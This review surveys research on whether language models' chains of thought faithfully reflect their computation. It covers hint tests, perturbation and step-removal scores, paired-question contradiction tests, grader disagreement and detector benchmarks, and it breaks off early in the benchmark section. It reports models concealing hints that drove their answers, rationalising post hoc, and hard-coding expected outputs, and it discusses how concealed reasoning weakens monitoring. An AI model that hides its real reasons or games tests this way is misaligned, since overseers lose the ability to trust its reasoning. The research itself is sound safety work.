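# Research on chain-of-thought faithfulness: detection, verification, training and analysis

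## What is chain-of-thought faithfulness, and how is research on it divided?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model can reach an answer one way and write out different reasoning that looks better. Researchers study how often this happens and how an outside observer could detect it, and some try to prevent it through training.

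The simplest way to get a chain of thought is to ask for one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes two forms of this prompting. In the few-shot form, the user puts examples with written-out steps before the question. In the zero-shot form, the user adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. For example, the user might ask how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. With the added phrase, a model writes that 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, and then answers 4. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out reasoning like this without being asked. Their developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a simple program checks the final answer and the model earns a reward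 if it passes, regardless of the steps in between.

Writing out the steps helps a language model because it allows more computation. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box* that each token the model writes is fed back as input, which allows another pass through all the layers. The gains are largest in mathematics and symbolic logic and often negligible on questions that mainly test knowledge. Pan and colleagues also review experiments in which models solved hard problems after writing only dots where the reasoning would go. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words, so a chain of thought can help the model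 without informing its reader.

People still read chains of thought because a written derivation lets an expert check the work or a developer find a bug, and gives a safety team some chance of noticing a bad intention before the model acts on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depends on the chain accurately describing the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous systems. These are estimates, because GPT-4o saw only excerpts, but even half the overall share would mean that many papers rely on an untested assumption.

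### What the word means

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the generation process in two lines. Given a prompt $x$, the model first samples its reasoning $r$ and then its answer $y$:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$$

The prompt $x$ appears in both, so the model can use it directly when writing the answer and doesn't have to rely on $r$. Bao and colleagues, as reported by Wang and colleagues, distinguish three possible arrangements. In a causal chain, the prompt produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. With a common cause, the prompt produces the reasoning and the answer separately. In a full connection, the answer draws on both the prompt and the reasoning. They found that reasoning was generally more faithful in a causal chain than in the other two arrangements.

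In an invented example, a multiple-choice question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The options are (A) 17 cm, (B) 30 cm, (C) 32 cm and (D) 60 cm, and the user adds that the answer is probably B. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides to get 30 cm, and picks B. Its reasoning doesn't mention the user's remark. But when an experimenter deletes the remark and asks again, the model adds only the two legs and picks A. No leading model of 2026 would need help with this question. The triangle comes from Barez and colleagues, and the planted remark follows a test that Turpin and colleagues devised in 2023.

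Is this trace (the chain of thought together with its answer) faithful? Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. That means a simplified causal model, which may leave out a great deal but has to get the important causes and their relations right. They break this down into four criteria:

- *Causal relevance*: each written step matters to the answer. If an editor negates "the third side is 13 cm" and the model still answers 30 cm, the step was irrelevant.
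- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the reasoning and not from something outside it. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 into its last step and its answer, the derivation was not the real reason.
- *Completeness*: the reasoning discloses all the critical causes. The user's remark tipped the model from A to B, and the trace leaves it out.
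- *Soundness*: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning. A model that works out the third side as 16 cm and later adds 13 cm without comment falls short.

Dependence and completeness are easy to confuse, and the same written derivation could fail completeness alone or both. If the remark made the model check more carefully, so that it found the missing side and computed the answer from there, the answer does depend on the written steps and only completeness fails. If the remark determined the answer before the first step, the derivation is a post-hoc rationalisation, reasoning written to justify an answer that the model reached in another way, and dependence fails too.

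Soundness fits less well than the other three criteria. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well as true to the decision process. The 2026 version calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but it also describes the four criteria as jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile. The benchmark *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is clearer. Its instructions for the judge state that a chain of thought can contain a wrong calculation and still be faithful. This usage seems better. If the model's computation did include a wrong sum, someone looking for the error needs a trace that shows it, and labelling that trace "unfaithful" would lead them to look elsewhere.

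Correctness of the steps is a separate property, called *validity*: each step follows from the question and the steps before it. Every step in the triangle trace is valid, but the trace is incomplete and therefore not fully faithful.

A correct answer is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) starts from the observation that a right answer does not establish that the model relied on the steps it wrote. Some researchers have nonetheless mixed correctness with faithfulness. Among the measures that Wang and colleagues survey, one counts a trace as faithful when the answer and the process are both correct, and another when the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong. The triangle trace counts as faithful under both measures.

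*Plausibility* is how convincing a chain of thought is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Sun separates it from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as knowing when to overrule the model. A fluent but unfaithful explanation is worse than a clumsy one because people are more likely to believe it. Wang and colleagues cite storytelling and educational tools as uses where plausibility is what matters, but it is not what matters in medical diagnosis.

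Safety researchers often care about *monitorability*, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from its chain of thought. Barez and colleagues note that a monitor benefits as long as the model writes down some information about a malicious intent, even if much else is missing. For example, a monitor can flag a coding agent that writes "I'll hard-code the expected outputs". A chain of thought can also be accurate without being useful to a monitor. The triangle trace gets the geometry right but doesn't help an observer predict that this model gives way to its users' opinions.

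In work on hallucination, "faithfulness" often refers to a different property, the output's agreement with the user's input. A trace can have this property and still be inaccurate about how the model got to its answer.

Barez and colleagues defend holding a model's explanations to a stricter standard than a person's, even though people rationalise too and nobody demands that a doctor's account of a diagnosis match the firing of her neurons. They argue that people in critical fields can be cross-examined against documents and licences, that training can push a model to hide an objective in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) without ever writing it down, and that we may inspect a model's activations where we may not inspect a person's thoughts. The point about training is the strongest, because a doctor's explanations have not been through thousands of rounds of optimisation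 against whoever reads them.

### Four strands of research

Researchers ask four different things about a trace like the one for the triangle.

Detection researchers test whether a trace is unfaithful. In a hint test, they run the question with and without the user's remark, and if the answer changes from A to B, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the remark. In a perturbation test, they leave the prompt alone and cut, corrupt or reword the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. The triangle trace fails the hint test, which is evidence of unfaithfulness, but Zaman and Srivastava (2026) warn in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that missing hint words alone do not prove it. According to Sun's summary of their argument, the trace may be incomplete because the model can write only a limited amount. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that mentions the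 hint may still have written other steps that did not contribute to its answer.

Verification checks whether the steps in the reasoning follow. A program translates the reasoning into formal statements (autoformalisation), and a solver or proof checker checks them. For example, the steps 5² + 12² = 169, √169 = 13 and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 all pass. The check doesn't involve the model that wrote the steps, so the same derivation would also pass if it came from a textbook.

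Training research tries to change the model, mostly to improve its reasoning. RLVR gives the triangle trace the full reward because B is correct, and it would give the same reward to a trace that admitted to following the user. To get disclosure, a developer needs a training signal that favours it, such as pairs of traces in which the preferred one acknowledges the user's remark. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, points out that researchers have mostly used faithfulness metrics for evaluation and could also use them as training objectives. One concern is that this might improve the model's score on the metric without making the model more faithful.

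In analysis, researchers study the model's internals. They might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from internal activations, to see whether "B" is already present before the first line of the derivation. If the probe finds it, this correlation proves only that the information is present, as Pan and colleagues stress. To show that the information caused the answer, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching, in which they replace the original activations with those from a run without the remark and see whether the answer goes back to A.

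| Strand | Takes as input | Access to the model | Delivers | Leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The prompt and the trace, often with edited copies of either | Usually text only; some methods need answer probabilities or activations | A score or label for a trace, or a rate for a model | Whether the score tracks the internal computation |
| Verification | The question and the written steps | None beyond the text | A verdict on each step | Whether the model used the steps |
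| Training | A model, data, and a reward or preference signal | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes them | A changed model | Whether anything improved beyond the signal |
| Analysis | Activations from one or more runs | Weights and activations | An account of which internal states carry or cause the answer | How much of the computation the account covers |

The strands of research are all needed because they detect different failures, as examples from Barez and colleagues show. When a biased prompt drives the answer and the model rationalises it, experiments with hints or reordered options can expose this without examining the model's internals. If the model silently corrects an error (16 cm in one line, 13 cm in the next), a careful reader can find the inconsistency from the text alone. A latent shortcut, where the model recalls a memorised pattern while writing out a coherent method,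 leaves no trace in the text, so by their account only methods that examine the model's internals can detect it. They consider the rationalised answer more harmful because it is actively misleading, while the chain that covers a shortcut is "lossy, not false" and can be useful once someone has validated it.

### Other ways to divide the field

Surveys tend to divide the research in different ways. The most practical division is between external and internal methods. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing detectors into those that use the model's outputs and those that use snapshots of its activations. Anyone who can access a model only through a company's interface can use only external methods. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) divides the 11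 baseline methods in its experiments more finely. Apart from two simple baselines, it separates methods that edit the reasoning, methods that track the answer's probability, language models acting as judges, and methods built on circuits (the subnetworks that carry out a computation).

Sun divides tests of faithfulness into contextual, parametric and mechanistic. A contextual test changes the text, but the model can often rebuild a deleted step from what it knows. In a parametric test, the researcher makes the model unlearn the content of one step and checks whether the answer changes. Later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also change the scores substantially. Mechanistic tests compare the written reasoning with internal features or circuits and may capture only part of what the model does. This division is useful for choosing a test. It sorts tests by where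 the experimenter intervenes, and it leaves out verification because it covers only tests.

Liu and colleagues sort earlier work by scope (whether a method judges the whole chain or single steps), evidence (what it relies on, such as edited reasoning, planted cues or internal circuits) and objective (whether it aims to diagnose the model or improve it). This scheme groups formal checking of steps with unlearning and circuit analysis as step-level methods. The survey by Wang and colleagues on trustworthiness divides research into measuring, understanding and improving faithfulness, and places symbolic solvers under improving. There is a case for that placement, because in Faithful CoT, which the survey covers, the model translates the question into symbolic steps and a program such as a Python interpreter computes the answer from them, so the answer depends on the steps by construction. But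 the guarantee does not cover the translation. If the user's remark influenced how the model set up the triangle problem, the interpreter would compute an answer from that setup without revealing the influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that symbolic approaches do not extend to open-ended reasoning, which cannot feasibly be translated into symbols.

Classifying verification under "improving faithfulness" can make a proof that the steps follow logically look like evidence that the model used them. The fourfold division keeps these two questions separate. It also separates two questions about training, whether a model reasons better on benchmarks and whether it reports its reasoning more accurately, because the first doesn't guarantee the second.

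The division also blurs elsewhere, because methods from one strand are used in others. VERITAS, a system built by Wang, He and colleagues, extracts features from internal activations at successive layers and points in the reasoning and feeds them to a classifier. It therefore uses material from analysis to produce a detector's label. Liu and colleagues combine three strands. They map which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one, much as a verifier would. They then measure how far the model's predictions depend on the earlier steps, and count as unfaithful any dependence that the justifying steps do not account for. From this they derive objectives for fine-tuning. Their measure takes the prompt as given, so it does not count a model as unfaithful for relying on a hint in the prompt, and the triangle trace could be rated faithful.

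This disagreement is more about what faithfulness is than about how to classify papers. *Lie to Me* cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that the term has several valid definitions, depending on how one measures it, and Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that different measures give divergent results on the same data. Sun's FaithMATE framework trains a model to improve on one faithfulness metric and then checks whether the others improve too. Gains on one contextual metric did not consistently carry over to the rest, and Sun concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and should not be substituted for one another. A claim that a model is "60% faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

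## How can unfaithful reasoning be detected from a model's behaviour?

Most black-box tests for unfaithful reasoning require only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its replies, but a few also need the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a feature to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the answer to every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. They also edited some questions so that a stereotype would favour one option. The models moved towards the favoured answer, and their chains of thought rarely mentioned what had influenced them.

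Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise such a feature, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. This objection is fair for the pattern of (A)s, but less so for a user's remark, which the model can quote. Even with the pattern, the reasoning misleads readers about why the model chose its answer.

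Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic, the AI company where most of them worked, compares the design to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student mentions the note. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). There were six types of hint:

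- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern in the options
- metadata containing the answer
- grading code that gave the answer away
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, together with the answer.

Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong.

The researchers determine whether the model used a hint by comparing its answers with and without it. In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers D to the plain question and C when the metadata points to C, but its reasoning doesn't mention relying on the metadata. Across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But for the class of hints that includes unauthorised access, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

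The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to be brief. They also tended to disclose the hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic notes that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. A model might be unable to leave out its real reasons on a task it can only solve by writing out its steps.

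Richard Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Lie to Me*. He used 498 questions from the same two benchmarks and versions of the same six hint types, always pointing to a wrong answer. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each type. *Lie to Me* states the rule for influence explicitly. If $a_{\text{base}}$ is the answer without the hint, $a_{\text{hint}}$ the answer with it and $a_{\text{target}}$ the answer it points to, the hint influenced the model when

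$$a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}}$$

The disclosure rate is the share of these influenced cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

This rule leaves out any case where the model would have picked the hinted answer anyway, even if the hint made it more confident. It also counts cases where the model changed its answer for some other reason and happened to land on the target. Young's data allow a rough estimate of how much the second problem matters. When he reordered the options so that the target came first, his version of the visual hint, models switched to the target in only 186 of nearly 6,000 runs (about 3%). With the five hints written in words, they switched in 10,276 of about 30,000 runs (34%), so chance can explain only a small part of those switches. Chance could matter more for the consistency hint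 (the claim about an earlier answer), where models switched in only 11% of runs. Some of that hint's low disclosure rate may come from switches it didn't cause.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). For example, OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B have the same number of parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

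DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show which figure is more accurate for the original hints.

The rate also depends on which part of the output the grader reads. When Young searched for keywords, he found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Final answers are normally short and leave out most of the reasoning, though *Lie to Me* describes the gap as suppression. The gap matters mainly when a provider shows users only the answer.

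### How much depends on the grader

A hint test needs a grader to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran different graders on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. One of the two main graders was a pipeline that first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted any match as faithful, and a panel of three language models voted on the remaining cases. The other was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rate was 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet.

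| Hint type | Influenced cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading key | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For the professor's opinion, the two graders agreed on 56.5% of cases. Two graders who labelled cases at random, but with the same overall rates, would agree on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, hardly better than chance. The pipeline counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases.

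In the typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The pipeline marks the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet marks it as unfaithful because it treats the professor as incidental to an independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible and calls the first *mention* and the second *dependence*. But the experiment has shown that the model gives a different answer when the professor is absent, so the claim to have arrived at B independently is misleading, though the mention is still useful as a warning sign. The pipeline is therefore the better grader if the goal is to alert a monitor, and Sonnet is better if the goal is to get a complete explanation.

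Sonnet was the more lenient grader on metadata hints because it accepted vague phrases, such as "the expected format", that contain none of the keywords.

The choice of grader can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which grader was right more often. He also reports 74.4% for the text patterns alone, but his rates by hint type imply about 82%, which makes that figure less reliable than the other two. He advises publishing the grader's full prompt and a range of rates from at least two graders.

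### Editing the written reasoning

Perturbation tests keep the question and change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four such tests and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question and treated each sentence as a step. Most chains had three to six sentences.

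In *early answering*, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each step and ask for the answer at once. If the model gives the same answer however little of its reasoning it receives, the rest of the reasoning probably came after the decision. The score is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer matches the original against how much of the reasoning remains. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on the easy version of ARC, a set of school science questions.

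In *added mistakes*, another model rewrites one step to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and chooses 7.2%. When the researchers change 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculates 6%, which isn't among the options, and picks 4.67% instead, which shows that its answer depended on the written step. The benchmarks ranked in almost the same order as they did for early answering, with scores from 0.52 for AQuA to 0.07 for the easy ARC questions.

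In *paraphrasing*, a model that hasn't seen the question rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continues from the new wording. This tests whether the original wording encodes hidden information. Lanham and colleagues found no sign that it does, because accuracy stayed about the same.

The fourth test, *filler tokens*, replaces the whole chain of thought with dots. If a model did better with dots than with no reasoning, it would be using the extra computation for something it doesn't write down. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the benchmarks. This result is from one 2023 model, and Pan and colleagues review experiments in which models did benefit from dots.

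Removing all the reasoning before a model answers also gives a quick way to compare models. On seven of the eight benchmarks, this changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The data support the claim that the larger model needed its written reasoning less often, which is narrower than Lanham and colleagues' conclusion that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The larger model answered 96% of the easy ARC questions correctly without a chain of thought, so removing the chain could change few answers. Parcalabescu and Frank make the same criticism of the tests in general. Lanham and colleagues also warn that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. They had no independent way to find out what the model was computing.

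### Scoring one step at a time

A changed answer is a crude measure, because a deletion can make the model much less sure of its answer without changing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore score a corrupted chain of thought by how far the probability of the original answer falls. The step-removal score applies this subtraction to one step at a time. If $r$ is a chain of thought with $T$ steps, $r_{-i}$ is the same chain without step $i$, and $y$ is the answer the model gave to the prompt $x$, the score is

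$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\,p(y \mid x, r) - p(y \mid x, r_{-i})\,\right]$$

For example, in the triangle problem with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model writes three steps and assigns a probability of 0.92 to option B (30 cm). This probability is invented for illustration.

| Step deleted | Probability of B | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm" | 0.88 | 0.04 |
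| "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm" | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| "30 cm is option B" | 0.87 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.04 + 0.27 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.12. If the user's remark had determined the answer before the model wrote anything, all three drops and the score would be close to 0.

The example also shows why a small drop is ambiguous. The first step is essential to the calculation, but deleting it has little effect because the second step still contains the number 13. The model can also match 30 cm to option B by rereading the question. Averaging can also hide large effects. If deleting one step lowers the probability by 0.3 and deleting another raises it by 0.3, the two changes cancel out. Taking absolute values avoids this but no longer distinguishes steps that support the answer from steps that work against it.

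### Comparing attributions and asking a judge

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, leaves both the question and the reasoning as they are. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, which here are the tokens of the prompt. The researcher hides different subsets of the tokens to measure how much each one contributes to the answer, then does the same for the reasoning. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions and runs from −1 to 1. In the triangle example, the user's remark might contribute most to the answer while the lengths of the sides contribute most to the reasoning, which would give a low score.

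The calculation takes a lot of compute. A prompt with 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank test only a random sample. Even with sampling, Sun and colleagues found the method too slow for training and used it only for evaluation.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the other tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful model should pass, but so could a model that computed its answer and its explanation in separate ways that happened to agree. This limits what any black-box test can prove, though a failure is still useful evidence if the test is well designed.

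A prompted judge is the easiest method to apply. The researcher gives another language model the question, the reasoning and instructions for judging whether the reasoning is faithful. In a hint test, the judge's task is narrow because the experiment has already identified the influence. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 for this, at about half a cent per case. A judge can also check an ordinary trace for contradictions or for steps that don't lead to the answer, but with only the text as evidence, it may approve a plausible rationalisation.

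### Asking the opposite question

All the hint tests rely on an artificial cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without one. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. One correct answer is Yes and the other is No, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself.

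For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents and again answered No, this time incorrectly. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each chain of thought looks reasonable alone, but the first compares the latitudes of places on different continents and the second rejects such comparisons.

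Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other subjects, and collected ten responses to each question from 15 frontier models and one pretrained model. Models also contradict themselves through ordinary mistakes, so a pair had to meet three conditions to count as unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
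- Its answers to that group of questions (all those about which book is shorter, for example) leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates are compatible with the much higher ones from hint tests because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had worked, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those the model answered correctly. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly, because it invented reasons for its answers to questions it had previously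 declined to answer for lack of information.

The results were fairly stable. Changing the sampling temperature (how random the responses are) made little difference for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

The cause of the contradictions is less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards Yes or No and then write a justification. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls. In that case, each chain of thought could accurately report the facts the model used, and the error would be in its recall. But they point out that models often keep the facts the same for one version of the question and alter them for the other, and that probes can partly predict the leaning before the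 reasoning begins. This makes rationalisation the more likely explanation for many of the question pairs, though not for any particular one.

The paper also describes "unfaithful illogical shortcuts" in answers to hard mathematics problems. A model reaches a correct conclusion through a step that doesn't follow, presents that step as part of a proof, and then classifies it as illogical when asked about it separately.

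### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, because the chain of thought has to compress a computation spread across many parts of the network into a short text and will leave things out.

As in earlier work, three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, tested on three question-answering datasets, left the hint out of their reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares that marked the suggested option. For the metadata and the squares, the share was nearly 100%.

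Some chains of thought that fail the hint test still affect the answer. One study replaced the reasoning in these cases with dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. With two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the highest figure was 72%. A test that makes a model unlearn individual steps found at least one influential step in at least half of the traces it could assess from Llama-3.2-3B.

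In another experiment, they sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. If $n$ responses switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of these mentioned the hint, the estimate is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the curves for the small models barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models could report the hint but often ran out of room, and the flat curves as a sign of something closer to real unfaithfulness.

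This evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure can never fall as $k$ grows, whatever the cause of the omissions. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its responses would score $1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$ after 16 attempts, while one that mentioned it in 0.5% would score only 0.08. So different base rates alone can produce a steep curve or a flat one. Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure can't distinguish their explanation from cherry-picking in individual cases, but they believe the overall pattern fits their explanation better. Users also normally read only one response.

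Their strongest argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

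In the triangle example, suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.10 without the user's remark. Adding the remark but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Leaving the remark out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70, so the indirect effect is 0.60. Most of the remark's influence would then pass through the written steps, even though they never mention the remark.

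When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because with metadata its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

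These results count against the view that reasoning which omits a hint is always added after the model has decided and plays no part in the answer. But an indirect effect doesn't show that the reasoning steps describe the model's computation. Models often state their answer in their reasoning, and some of the effect may come from the model reading "the answer is B" and repeating it. Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording whole chains of thought for a similar reason.

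Zaman and Srivastava also relied on an unreliable grader, a language model that decided which chains of thought mentioned the hint. They report that it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. If these figures come from the same labelled sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, and a grader that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. This check supports those two results more than it supports faithful@k, which depends on the grader recognising mentions.

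Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and recommend using it alongside tests of whether the reasoning affects the answer. This sensibly corrects papers that treat a model's failure to mention the hint as proof of post-hoc rationalisation. The omission still matters for monitoring, even if the written steps contributed to the answer.

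## Do the detection methods measure faithfulness?

To test a detector of unfaithful reasoning, researchers need traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* defines a detector as a function that takes a question and a chain of thought and returns 1 if the chain fails to reflect the model's internal reasoning, and 0 if it succeeds. Researchers cannot observe that reasoning directly, so they cannot look up the correct output for a given trace.

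Researchers therefore have to get the labels from somewhere else. Some have asked experts to judge the text. Others have edited models to establish which fact an answer should rest on, or built tasks in which the output shows how the model must have reached it.

### Labels from expert readers

*FaithCoT-Bench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, contains over 1,000 labelled traces. Its 378 questions come from LogiQA (logical deduction), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AQuA (algebra word problems) and HLE-Bio (the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam). Four models answered them: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

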